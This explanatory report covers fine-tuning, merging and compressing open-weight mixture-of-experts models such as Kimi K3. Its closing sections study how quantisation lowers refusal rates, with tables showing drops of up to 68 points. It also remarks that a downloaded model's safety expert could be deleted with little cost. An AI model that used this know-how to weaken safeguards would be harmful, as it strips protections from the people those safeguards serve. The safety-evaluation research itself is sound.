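Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while an adapter adds a trainable correction to some of the tables. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which researchers at Microsoft published in 2021. It writes the correction as the product of two thin tables:

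W′ = W + A × B

If W has m rows and n columns, A has m rows and r columns, and B has r rows and n columns. The number r, called the rank, is small, often between 8 and 64. A × B has the same shape as W, but the software trains r × (m + n) numbers instead of m × n. Either A or B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

Unsloth gives the example of a dense model's table with 4,096 rows and about 12,000 columns, or roughly 49 million weights. At rank 64, the adapter has 64 × (4,096 + 12,000) numbers, or about 1 million, which is 2% of the table's size.

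The saving is smaller in a mixture of experts, because the tables are smaller and there are many more of them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each expert's tables measure 2,048 by 768. An adapter of rank 64 adds 180,224 numbers to each table, or 11% of the table's size. The model has 48 layers, each with 128 experts, and each expert has three such tables. Adapting all of them takes 3.3 billion numbers at rank 64 and about 415 million at rank 8.

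### Training on a quantised base

The original weights don't change, so the software can store them in compressed form. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers and Pagnoni (2023) kept them at 4 bits and trained 16-bit adapters on top. The software converts each layer's weights back to 16 bits when it needs them, then discards the converted copy. It passes the error signal back through these weights to reach the adapters, but adjusts only the adapters. Dettmers and Pagnoni fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model this way on one 48 GB graphics card, and report that it matched the performance of ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning.

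Adding a trained adapter to the base produces 16-bit weights again. *QA-LoRA* (2023) warns that rounding them again can reduce accuracy a lot, especially at very low precision. Publishers can avoid this by keeping the adapter separate. The release that *edge0* describes stores the 4-bit weights and the adapter in one folder, and the program applies both.

The method now also works on MoE models. According to Qwen, Unsloth's software can fine-tune Qwen3-30B-A3B in 17.5 GB of graphics memory, which fits on a 24 GB consumer card. Unsloth says fine-tuning the model with its base weights at 16 bits takes 63 GB.

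Software support is uneven, however. *Unsloth Adds Part-by-Part Qwen3.5 Fine-Tuning*, a post on a small news site, reports that Unsloth advises against QLoRA for the newer Qwen3.5 MoE models because of limits in the library that handles the 4-bit weights. This is probably because recent versions of Transformers store all of a layer's experts as one block, while the library expects separate tables. A program can get around this by compressing each expert separately and decompressing only those the router selects.

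### How much memory training takes

Ordinary full training needs about 16 bytes for every parameter:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, at 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient (how the error changes with the weight), at 16 bits | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the weight, at 32 bits | 4 |
| Two running averages of past gradients, at 32 bits each | 8 |

A model with 35 billion parameters therefore needs 35 billion × 16 bytes = 560 GB, or seven 80 GB data-centre cards, before counting activations. At 4 bits, the same weights take 35 billion × 0.5 bytes = 17.5 GB, and only the adapters need gradients and running averages. An adapter with 100 million numbers adds about 1.6 GB, but the 3.3 billion numbers in the example above would add 53 GB, three times as much as the 4-bit base model.

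The 17.5 GB is a minimum for the weights alone. Unsloth's 4-bit files for running Qwen4-35B-A3B take up 20.5 to 24.7 GB.

During fine-tuning, activations can need more memory than the weights. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, describe preparing a model for fine-tuning at the Vector Institute in Canada. The model has 35.26 billion parameters and processes video, audio and text. Storing its weights at 4 bits reduced their size from 70.5 GB to 17.85 GB, but memory use still peaked at 60 GB with the longest input, 28,746 tokens. The peak would have been higher if the software had scored every possible next token at every position. It scored them only at the roughly 350 positions in the answer, which reduced the memory for this step from 23.3 GB to 0.3 GB.

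### What is harder about training a mixture of experts

ElKady and colleagues first tried to split the model across four 80 GB cards with two standard tools, and all five set-ups failed. They blame the unpredictable routing, which forces the software to collect all 128 experts in a layer. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because one layer's experts take up little more than 1 GB at 16 bits, while the three set-ups that ran out of memory used about 78 GB per card, more than the whole model takes up. The other two crashed because of incompatible software. They succeeded by placing complete layers on each card.

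Uneven use of the experts, already a problem in pretraining, can return in fine-tuning, because text on a narrow subject may hardly reach some of them. Developers can add a penalty for uneven routing to the training objective. ElKady and colleagues give the version from Google's Switch Transformer:

penalty = α × E × Σ f_i × P_i

Here E is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens sent to expert i, P_i is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts used equally, the sum multiplied by E is 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, it is 4. Under a strong penalty, the router sends tokens to less suitable experts, which can undo the specialisation from pretraining.

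Training can also change the router, which may then send tokens to experts that never learned to process them. Unsloth therefore freezes the router by default, but routing can still shift because training other parts of the model changes the router's inputs.

The choice of experts seems to depend more on topic in later layers. ElKady and colleagues compared which experts their model used for 13 video topics, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The average was 0.97 in the first 28 layers and 0.88 across all 48, which implies about 0.75 in the last 20. Training on a new topic would probably change the routing mostly in those later layers.

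### Repairing a model after compression

Someone fine-tuning an MoE model also has to choose which parts to train. Hyeon and Do (2026), in *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression*, compared the options for models already reduced to fewer experts. They compressed an Alibaba model and a Google model with two pruning and two merging methods, including REAP, keeping 50%, 62.5% or 75% of the experts. They then trained each compressed model once on 3,000 short web texts.

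The researchers tested 13 strategies. Twelve involved training one of six sets of weights with either ordinary next-token prediction or distillation, in which the compressed model learns to match the original's probabilities. The thirteenth matched only the routers' scores and gained 0.06 points. The table shows the gains for five of the six sets, averaged over 28 tests. Compute is given in GPU-hours, adjusted for how busy the GPUs were.

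| Weights trained | Gain, next-token prediction | Gain, distillation | Cost, next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router only | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Router and 8 busiest experts per layer | 1.21 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Router and 50 busiest experts per layer | 1.97 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| Router and all experts | 2.31 | 1.51 | 0.61 |
| All weights | 3.49 | 2.19 | 0.62 |

Training only the busiest experts took more computing resources than training everything, because the software first had to identify them. Training the router alone hardly helped. After compression, only 8–32% of routing decisions still selected the same experts as before. In the other cases, retraining the router could change the mix of the remaining experts but couldn't restore a missing expert's output. Training attention as well as the experts helped further, probably because errors from the experts spread to the rest of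 the model.

Compression had lowered the average score from 48.4 to 39.0, so the best strategy recovered 37.3% of the loss. That average hides large differences between lightly and heavily compressed models:

| Experts kept | Score after compression | Score after training all weights | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34.6 | 35.9 | 9% |
| 62.5% | 38.8 | 42.3 | 36% |
| 75% | 43.5 | 49.3 | 119% |

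Training helped least where compression had done the most damage. The lightly compressed models scored higher than the originals, which suggests that part of the gain came from fitting the tests' format better. Results also varied by task. Scores on step-by-step reasoning rose from 45.0 to 54.1, close to the original 58.9, but coding fell slightly, from 24.3 to 23.8, against an original 37.4. General web text evidently can't restore lost programming ability, at least in such a small amount. None of the models had more than 100 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

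Hyeon and Do also ran six tests related to behaviour and safety, using models trained on 1,024 texts. On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for building weapons or attacking computers, compression lowered the score from 50.8% to 43.7%. Repairing the model by training all its weights raised the score to 47.7%, recovering more than half of the loss. Compression also lowered the score for following instructions from 85.3% to 76.1%, and the repair lowered it further to 72.0%. These tests don't measure refusals directly, but they support Hyeon and Do's warning that a repaired model needs its own safety evaluation.

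### Assembling a model from the experts of two others

People can also combine released models without any training. Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly of Experts*, did this at TNG Technology Consulting, a German company, with two DeepSeek models of 671 billion parameters each. R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, while V3-0324 answers more directly. Their method goes through the files table by table and calculates

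new table = λ × R1's table + (1 − λ) × V3-0324's table

The user can choose any λ from 0 to 1 and can limit the mixing to certain parts of the model. Mixing is simple arithmetic on files, so the time it takes grows in proportion to the model's size.

For the model they released, DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, Klagges and colleagues set λ to 1 for the routed experts and 0 for everything else, so it has R1's routed experts and V3-0324's attention, shared experts and routers. They report that it reasons about as well as R1 with about 40% fewer output tokens, which makes it faster and cheaper to run.

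The makers reported these results themselves, and their main score averages only a mathematics competition and a set of chat questions. They also suggest that R1's reasoning ability lies mainly in its routed experts. This is plausible but not very specific, since those experts contain nearly all of the model's weights.

Other values of λ also gave working models. Reasoning scores rose gradually with R1's share, but the style of the answers changed suddenly. Models with an R1 share of at least 0.504 usually wrote the marker that ends R1's reasoning, and those with less generally didn't.

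*IsabeLLM* (2026), an outside study of automated theorem proving, tested a later Chimera with three DeepSeek parents. The Chimera averaged 1.06 attempts per successful proof, compared with 1.31 for R1. It also responded faster, but the two models use the same number of weights per token, so any difference in tokens per second probably came from how they were hosted.

### Why the parents need a common ancestor

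Both parents of the first Chimera are fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-V3. Expert 17 in a given layer of R1 began as the same network as expert 17 in V3-0324 and still has a similar function, so V3-0324's router can send it suitable tokens. If two models were trained separately from random weights, experts with the same number could have different functions, even if the models had identical dimensions.

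The same problem occurs inside each network. Suppose a tiny network has two units. The first takes x and multiplies it by 3, and the second takes y and multiplies it by 5, so the output is 3x + 5y. Another network computes the same result with the units in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks' weights produces two identical units, each of which takes half of x plus half of y and multiplies the sum by 4. Together they output 4x + 4y instead of the correct 3x + 5y.

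Klagges and colleagues describe related models as lying in a shared "loss valley", meaning that mixtures of their weights also have low error. Models with a common ancestor can still diverge too far for this to hold. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) averaged specialised models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model. When the specialists had only been post-trained, the averaged model scored 36.9 across seven areas, compared with 31.3 for the starting model. When they had also gone through a longer middle stage of training, the averaged model scored 6.5.

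Merging can also fail to preserve both parents' behaviour. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) found that merging a model that reasons at length with one that answers directly produced a model with only one of the two modes, much like the sudden switch near 0.5 in TNG's experiments. Merges of models specialised in different fields improved in one field and got worse in the other. Training each parent on a mixture of goals reduced both problems, but someone merging models released by others can't change how those models were trained.

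### Adding experts trained separately

Another approach keeps the specialists as separate experts instead of averaging them. *MixtureKit* (2025), a framework for building MoE models from existing ones, traces it to Branch-Train-Merge, a 2022 method that trains copies of one model on different parts of the data. Morrison and colleagues extended the idea to post-training with a method called BAR. They took a dense chat model and kept its feed-forward networks as one fixed expert in each layer. They then separately trained four new experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. After combining all five in one model, they averaged the shared parts, such as attention, and trained only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

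| Area | Original model | With all four new experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.6 | 56.2 |
| Code | 11.8 | 49.9 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 45.6 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.0 |
| Chat | 48.9 | 38.7 |
| Average of seven areas | 31.3 | 49.1 |

The gains are large for a model that had already been post-trained, although it became worse at chat. Repeating the middle stage and post-training on all the data together gave a slightly better average of 50.5. However, that approach requires the original pretraining checkpoint, and changing one area later means retraining everything. With BAR, a developer can replace one expert and retrain only the router.

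Adding the safety expert last raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0 and left the mathematics and code scores almost unchanged. Someone who downloaded such a model could presumably delete that expert with little effect on the model's other abilities.

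## How quickly and how widely released models are modified

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026 China time, which was the evening of 26 July in the United States. According to LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out*, the company had promised them by 27 July. Within five days, other people had published versions less than a quarter of the original size, though most of the smallest were too slow or too damaged for real work.

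### Kimi K3's first weeks

Some companies had the weights before the public did. Baseten, a hosting company, could offer Kimi K3 immediately because Moonshot gave it early access, according to its *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*. People who wanted to run K3 themselves had to wait for smaller files. On the discussion page for Unsloth's *Kimi K3 GGUF*, one user asked where the GGUF files were, and another linked to a 555 GB version that Atomic Chat had already made. Unsloth announced its own 594 GB version on 29 July.

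By 31 July there was also a version for a single Mac. King of Computer Media's *Open-Source Startup Runs 2.8-Trillion-Parameter Kimi K3 Locally on a Mac Studio* (2026) describes how the start-up Pipe Network deleted 80% of the routed experts. This reduced the model to 350 GB, small enough for a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory. Pipe Network also published two 451 GB versions that keep more of the experts, one of them calibrated for Chinese and coding.

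On 6 August the South Korean company Nota announced versions of Kimi K3 with 25% and 50% of the experts removed. The Korean news agency Newspim (2026) reported that these need six and four of NVIDIA's B300 processors respectively, compared with eight for the original. NVIDIA released a conversion, *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* (2026), on 14 August.

These versions were soon out of date. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of a successor on 5 November, just over three months after K3. It has the same total and active parameter counts, so existing tools will probably work with few changes, but everyone has to remake their compressed files.

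### How large the original files are

Published sizes for the original K3 range from 1.4 to 1.6 TB. The most precise figure comes from *Kimi K3 Alis MLX Dynamic*, a page for another compressed version, which gives 1,561 GB. The model's dimensions lead to almost the same number:

- The routed experts have 2.72 trillion weights at 4.25 bits each, including scales, which take up 1,446 GB.
- The other 57 billion or so weights are at 16 bits and take up about 115 GB.

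Multiplying 2.8 trillion weights by exactly 4 bits, as the first section did, gives 1.4 TB, but this leaves out the scales and the 16-bit weights. Counting in binary units also gives about 1.4. Some software uses units of 2⁴⁰ bytes, which are about 10% larger than a terabyte (10¹² bytes), and 1,561 GB is 1.42 of those units. The 1.6 TB figure is 1,561 GB rounded.

The same breakdown predicts the size of a pruned version:

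size in GB = 115 + 1,446 × share of experts kept

runrunway's *Kimi-K3-REAP-224experts* keeps a quarter of the experts, for which the formula gives 476 GB. The uploader reports 475 GB. Nota's version with half the experts should take up about 838 GB, if Nota left the remaining weights as they were.

The Mac Studio's 512 GB of memory is measured in binary units and equals about 550 GB in the units used for file sizes. Unsloth's 594 GB version is therefore too large to fit, as is Atomic Chat's 555 GB version, though only slightly.

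### Loading, speed and ability

When people announce that they have "run" a large model, they may mean that it loads, that it is fast enough to use, or that it still works as well as the original, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

Speed matters more for K3 than for many models because it always reasons before it answers. According to Unsloth's guide, users can reduce the reasoning but can't turn it off. A reply of 5,000 tokens, including the reasoning, would take a little over two minutes at 36 tokens a second and almost seven hours at 0.2 tokens a second.

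Pipe Network's smallest version loads in about 66 seconds and generates 0.16 to 0.20 tokens a second. The Mac's memory is probably not the reason it is so slow. King of Computer Media gives 23 tokens a second for Moonshot's earlier K2 models on a Mac Studio. K3 uses about three times as many weights per token, and its attention weights are less compressed, which suggests a speed of around five tokens a second. The software is a more likely cause. If so, the speed could improve a lot on the same computer.

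Better software won't reduce the damage from pruning. According to Pipe Network's documentation, pruning causes repetitive lists and answers that drift from the prompt, although code remains coherent.

mlx-community's *Kimi-K3 MLX* goes further, with 160 experts per layer at 2 bits. At 181 GB, it is meant for a Mac with 192 GB of memory. The uploader tested three prompts. The model correctly began a function for merging intervals, but it continued "The capital of France is" by repeating the phrase, and its Chinese soon started to loop. The uploader calculates that a token now reaches only about 8.3 of the 16 experts the original router would have chosen. Lowering the number of experts per token didn't help, which suggests that the missing experts are the problem.

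runrunway's version shows how selective the damage can be. More than 99% of its calibration text was English. When someone asked for a story in Chinese, the model wrote a heading and then repeated one character about 2,400 times, while its English reasoning stayed coherent. It can write working code, but it sometimes adds pointless statements or damages a file while trying to repair it. runrunway calls it a research artifact and advises people who want a working K3 to use the original weights.

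The usual pruning statistics don't show when a model has lost a language. *Kimi K3 REAP 448experts*, a page for a version with half the experts, compares selections made with different calibration texts. The selections kept different experts but almost the same share of the total importance score, 62.6% and 62.5%.

Other people kept all the experts and left most of them on disk. *The WASTE inference engine* (Bambini) describes a program that reads K3's experts from an SSD as the router selects them. A post about it on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page reports 0.32 to 0.34 tokens a second on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. Each token needs about 17 GB of expert weights, and the laptop's SSD delivers 12.78 GB a second, so reading the weights for one token takes about 1.3 seconds. Without a better cache, that would limit the program to about 0.75 tokens a second even if the calculations took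 no time.

The post also reports that WASTE's results match a reference program's to within a few millionths, which is good evidence that the software calculates correctly. But WASTE first converts the experts to 3 bits, with an average weight error of 19.4%, so such a close match must come from running the same converted weights in both programs. The match therefore provides little evidence about whether K3 keeps its ability after the conversion.

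The table lists the evidence for each version. It includes *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* for comparison. That version keeps the experts at 4 bits and is the only one in the table whose maker compared its scores with the original's.

| Version | Size | Loads on | Tokens per second | Evidence of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe Network, 179 experts | 350 GB | One 512 GB Mac | 0.16–0.20 | Repeats itself and drifts; code holds up better |
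| mlx-community, 160 experts | 181 GB | A data-centre machine; not yet tried on a Mac | 3.93 | Three prompts, one answered correctly |
| runrunway, 224 experts | 475 GB | Four H200s | – | Works with faults in English; fails in Chinese |
| WASTE, all experts at 3 bits | 1,054 GB | 64 GB laptop with SSD | 0.32–0.34 | No task scores |
| Unsloth, 1-bit | 594 GB | Four B200s | 36 | 78.9% top-1 agreement; demonstrations |
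| Nota, half the experts | – | Four B300s | – | Better than uniform pruning on most tests |
| *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* | – | – | – | Four benchmarks within the margin of error |

Nota's half-size model outscored a model that lost the same share of experts from every layer, by 2.52 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and by 2.22 points on following instructions. These comparisons show that Nota's choice of experts was better than this alternative, but they don't measure how much ability Nota's model lost.

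Unsloth's 1-bit version is the most convincing of the heavily compressed ones. In a discussion on its download page, Unsloth showed this version building an animated aquarium that cracks and bursts, and reported 36 tokens a second on four B200s. Another user compared the 2-bit version, running on eight B200s, with Moonshot's hosted model, and an Unsloth developer remarked that the compressed model had made the glass disappear. These are single examples, and one participant asked for proper benchmarks across the different sizes because they found measures of agreement an unsatisfying substitute.

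A larger file isn't necessarily better either. Unsloth tested a 618.9 GB version from another uploader and measured a perplexity of 54.56, compared with 2.58 for its own smaller file and 1.46 for the original. Unsloth has an interest in this comparison, but the gap is too large for a small difference in method to explain.

### Why it takes days

Quantisation and pruning don't need Moonshot's unpublished training data, so a modifier can start as soon as the download finishes.

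Shared formats also save work. For another *Kimi K3 GGUF*, the uploader hudabey converted K3 to GGUF by rearranging the bytes, without changing the value of any expert weight. Pruning is almost as simple once the experts have scores, which runrunway calculated from 1.42 million tokens of calibration text. The same scores can be used to make a version of any size.

People who modify models also reuse each other's programs. Pipe Network wrote a converter that processes one layer at a time, so it never holds the full model in memory. mlx-community used this converter for its 181 GB version and published its importance scores with the weights, so anyone can check the selection or make a different one. According to runrunway, K3's licence permits all of this as long as people who share a derivative keep the copyright and permission notices.

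Supporting a new design is the slow part. K3 uses types of attention that existing programs didn't fully support, so Unsloth had to extend llama.cpp. It also had to add image input, convert the conversation format and raise a limit in the program that made large batches fail. Some converters leave out the difficult parts. Pipenetwork's *Kimi-K2.7-Code-MLX-4bit-hiprec*, for example, handles only text because the conversion dropped the image encoder.

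### Compressed versions on launch day

Developers can shorten this delay by sharing a model before release. Unsloth thanks Qwen for "day zero access" to Qwen4-35B-A3B, and suggests a 3-bit compressed version for an 18 GB device and a 4-bit one for a 24 GB device. Early access also helps the developer, because an error in the software or conversation format can make a good model look bad on its first day. Unsloth says it has worked with Meta, Google, Microsoft and others to fix bugs in their models.

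Meta optimised Muse Spark Open for the Mac Studio. The 8-bit version needs two of these machines, but at 4.5 bits the model would fit on one, taking up about 459 GB, or about 20 times the size of Qwen4's 4-bit files. A model that "runs locally on launch day" can therefore require a computer that many programmers already own or one that very few people would buy.

### How many people use the modified versions

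Hugging Face groups a model's derivatives into adapters, fine-tuned models, merges and quantised versions. It relies on uploaders to name the original model, so its lists miss derivatives whose uploaders didn't name it and those that were never published.

Download counts suggest that compressed versions are one of the main ways people get popular models. Unsloth says its versions of Qwen3.8 were downloaded more than 5.1 million times in five days. For comparison, gpt-oss-120b, a different and larger model, has a little over 3 million downloads a month from its original page. Nota claims 68,000 downloads in two weeks for its compressed version of Solar Open 2, a model from the Korean company Upstage. The Unsloth and Nota figures are self-reported. Downloads also overstate the number of users, since one person may try several sizes and automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly.

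Most derivatives get far less attention. Hugging Face counted 887 downloads in a month for mlx-community's K3 and 47 for runrunway's. Downloads vary widely even within one collection. The collection *Aiming to create the best quality quants for a single Mac Studio* lists four compressed models. A version of Kimi K2.6 has 201,000 downloads, and the other three have fewer than 3,000 in total. The Pipenetwork account offers NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3 Ultra at four precisions, and the two smallest have 277 and 247 downloads.

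A handful of well-known uploaders therefore probably determine which compressed version most people use. A mistake in one of Unsloth's popular files could reach more people than all the pruned versions of K3 combined. Testing the most popular files would also cover a large share of use, but it would miss people looking for a version without safeguards, who would go to a different page.

### What runs on which computer

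Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for the full K3, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. King of Computer Media estimates that 64 of NVIDIA's older H100s would cost more than $2.4 million. Moonshot's recommendation is for serving many people quickly. According to Nota, eight B300s are enough to run the model, and Unsloth's 1-bit version needs only four B200s.

Smaller models run on much cheaper machines. Unsloth's *Kimi-K2.6-GGUF* reports more than 40 tokens a second for a 340 GB version of that trillion-parameter model on machines with 350 GB of memory. WASTE reports 8.92 tokens a second for Kimi-Linear, which has 48 billion parameters, using 8 GB of memory. In the table, a model counts as useful if it generates at least several tokens a second and hasn't lost most of its experts. The table includes speeds from earlier sections.

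| Computer | Memory | Useful models | Reported tokens per second | Kimi K3 on similar hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop or PC | 18–24 GB | About 30–35 billion parameters, at 3–4 bits | 75 for Muse Glimmer on a high-end graphics card | Not practical |
| Gaming PC | 12 GB graphics card and 64 GB RAM | About 125 billion, at 2–3 bits | 53–94 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | About 0.3, from an SSD |
| Workstation | 350–512 GB | About 1 trillion, at 2–4 bits | 23 for K2 models on a Mac Studio | Up to 0.2, with 80% of experts removed |
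| Small server | Four to eight data-centre processors | 2.8 trillion, at 1–2 bits | 36 for Kimi K3 on four B200s | Useful, but little tested |

People can also run a model across several linked computers. MindStudio describes running K3 on four Mac Studios connected by six cables, one between each pair. The software splits the model evenly, so it works with two, four or eight machines but not three.

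Compression has therefore moved K3 from a large data-centre installation to a single server, but not to a home computer that most people could afford. A server is still much easier to get access to than 64 processors, because people can rent one by the hour. The user who tested the 2-bit version ran it on Amazon's cloud. This weakens the argument by Tse and colleagues that the largest models are mainly a concern with well-resourced actors, although using K3 this way still takes money and technical skill.

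### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the lag between open-weight and closed models as the number of months between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. The measured lag depends heavily on which test they use.

K3 is close to the best closed models on broad measures. King of Computer Media reports that it scores 57.11 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, compared with 59.86 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, Unsloth's guide lists K3 at 67.5, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 67.0 but below the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0. The gap is much larger in some other areas. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that an independent British test found K3's cyber abilities far behind the frontier, and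 that its mathematics also lags.

These comparisons use the full K3 on suitable hardware. Fitting the same ability on a consumer's computer takes longer, and this second delay depends on compression, memory prices and how capable developers can make small models. The lag between closed and open models could shrink to zero without changing the second delay if a company released weights as good as the best closed model but too large to run at home.

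For coding, waiting for a better small model seems to work better than compressing a huge one. Unsloth reports a score of 61.8 on DeepSWE v1.1 for Qwen4-35B-A3B, which is not far below K3's 67.5. Qwen4's 4-bit files fit on a 24 GB device. The two scores may come from different versions of the test, and Qwen4's is probably for the uncompressed model. Even so, the 181 GB version of K3 is more than seven times as large as Qwen4's 4-bit files and can't name the capital of France. A small model can't store as many facts as K3, so Qwen4's coding score doesn't show that it has caught up in areas such as biology or chemistry, where detailed knowledge matters more.

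## What compression does to safety behaviour when nobody intends it

The previous section's evidence on compressed versions of Kimi K3 didn't cover refusals. People who compress a model usually want it to be smaller or faster and don't mean to change what it refuses, but the weights they round or delete also produce its refusals. The measured effects range from almost nothing in many 4-bit models to a 68-percentage-point drop in one small model's refusal rate.

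### Comparing both models on the same requests

A typical safety test sends a model a set of harmful requests and measures its harmful compliance rate, the share it answers instead of refusing. Comparing the original's rate with the compressed model's shows only the net change. Suppose researchers send the same 1,000 requests to both:

| | Compressed model refuses | Compressed model answers |
|---|---|---|
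| Original refuses | 850 | 50 |
| Original answers | 50 | 50 |

The original and compressed models each answer 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, so both have a harmful compliance rate of 10%. But the compressed model answers 50 requests that the original refused, and some of these could be far more dangerous than the 50 it newly refuses. Paired testing reveals these changes by comparing the two models' answers to each request.

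The McNemar test then estimates whether the flips could be due to chance, leaving out requests that both models treated alike. If compression had no systematic effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. Ten flips would split 6–4 or more unevenly about 75% of the time, but 9–1 or more unevenly only about 2% of the time.

Some answers flip between safe and harmful even when nobody changes the model, because graphics cards can round numbers differently when the software groups requests differently. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured this by rerunning the same MoE models with the prompts in a different order. With Qwen1.5-MoE, 20 of 472 answers flipped between two runs, 9 towards harmful and 11 towards safe. Over 84 such comparisons, the net change was never more than 2.75 percentage points, so a difference of one or two points between a model and its compressed version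 is weak evidence that compression changed its safety behaviour.

Flips can also cancel out in tests of bias. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, a study of 50 quantised models, reports that up to 21% of individual answers changed between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. Answers the original model was unsure about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change. If a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 51% and the first word of an answer 49%, a small rounding error can reverse their order, but it almost never will if the probabilities are 99% and 1%.

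### Automated judges

These tests produce thousands of answers, so researchers usually have another AI model label them. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, used a Google model with 12 billion parameters as the judge, then had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 of the answers. The two agreed on 89.9% of them, and changing the judge did not overturn any of the ten cases in which he had found a dangerous loss of refusals. But he used no human labels, so mistakes that both judges made could have gone undetected.

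Judges can also mistake nonsense for compliance. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that one 8-bit method broke Google's Gemma-7B so badly that it wrote only irrelevant or invalid text. Two automated tests still gave the model a harmful compliance rate of 100%. The researchers excluded it from their analysis, but anyone who saw only the scores would have thought the unusable model was dangerous.

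### Studies of quantisation and refusal

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, collecting about 322,000 responses and using six models as judges. In seven of the nine tested models, 4-bit quantisation with AWQ left harmful compliance unchanged or lowered it. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safeguards before quantisation. Its harmful compliance rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

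Kadadekar compared six models with at most about 7 billion parameters in up to eight compressed formats. He looked for versions whose refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while a measure of text quality fell by no more than 2. Someone who checked only quality would probably approve these versions. He found nine:

| Format | Versions tested | Refusals fell, quality held | Largest change in refusal rate, by the judge's labels |
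|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit GGUF | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| 6-bit GGUF | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| 5-bit GGUF (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| 4-bit GGUF (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| 3-bit GGUF (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| 2-bit GGUF (Q2_K) | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| 4-bit AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

Among the GGUF formats, the changes were small down to 4 bits and grew at 3 and 2 bits. AWQ and GPTQ did far worse than GGUF at a nominal 4 bits. This may be partly because the GGUF format Q4_K_M keeps some tables at higher precision and uses almost 5 bits per weight.

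The largest loss was in Llama-3.2-1B. Its refusal rate, on Kadadekar's direct measure, fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, while its quality score rose by more than 8 points with both. Rounding doesn't normally improve a model that much, so something else may also have differed between the versions, such as the software or the conversation format. If so, his figures still describe what users of those files would get, but they overstate the effect of rounding.

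Both studies used AWQ, so the method alone can't explain why they disagree. The models probably matter more. According to Al Hakim and colleagues, Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) found that larger models behaved more consistently across quantisation methods than smaller ones. That study covered 66 quantised variants and found that quantisation could weaken safety behaviour. Quantisation-aware training tended to do more harm than quantisation after training.

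*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a result at the other extreme for Qwen3.6-27B, a dense Alibaba model tested at several sizes down to 1.13 bits per weight. The model refused 98% of directly harmful requests at every compressed size, even though its general knowledge score fell from 95.2% to 87.7% in the smallest version. That version uses a special format with the same precision throughout, so ordinary 1-bit files may behave differently.

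A model with weak safeguards is about equally likely to refuse or comply on more requests, so rounding can flip more of its answers. The flips don't always make it more harmful. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that Alibaba's own 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen1.5-MoE had a harmful compliance rate 8.5 points lower than the original, which answered almost half the requests in their test.

The sampling temperature, which sets how often the software picks a less likely token, may matter more than the number of bits. At a temperature of 1, Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53% for vulnerable models, even where the average compliance rate changed only modestly. The average therefore understates what a persistent user can get. If a model answers a request one time in ten, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. Quantisation and a high temperature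 did not consistently worsen each other's effects.

Kadadekar also built an index to predict which versions needed a full safety test. It measures how much the openings of a model's refusals have changed. It flagged all nine dangerous versions and one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed versions as low-risk. He chose the index's weights and cut-offs using the same 45 versions, so it may do worse on others. A much simpler measure, the change in how many different openings the refusals use, caught nine of those ten.

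### Languages other than English

Most of these tests were in English. Al Hakim and colleagues also sent harmful requests in Korean and Arabic to three dense models. The table shows the percentage of safe answers.

| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-7B**, original | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 93.4 | 43.9 | 55.8 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 93.7 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, original | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
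| 4-bit GPTQ | 78.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
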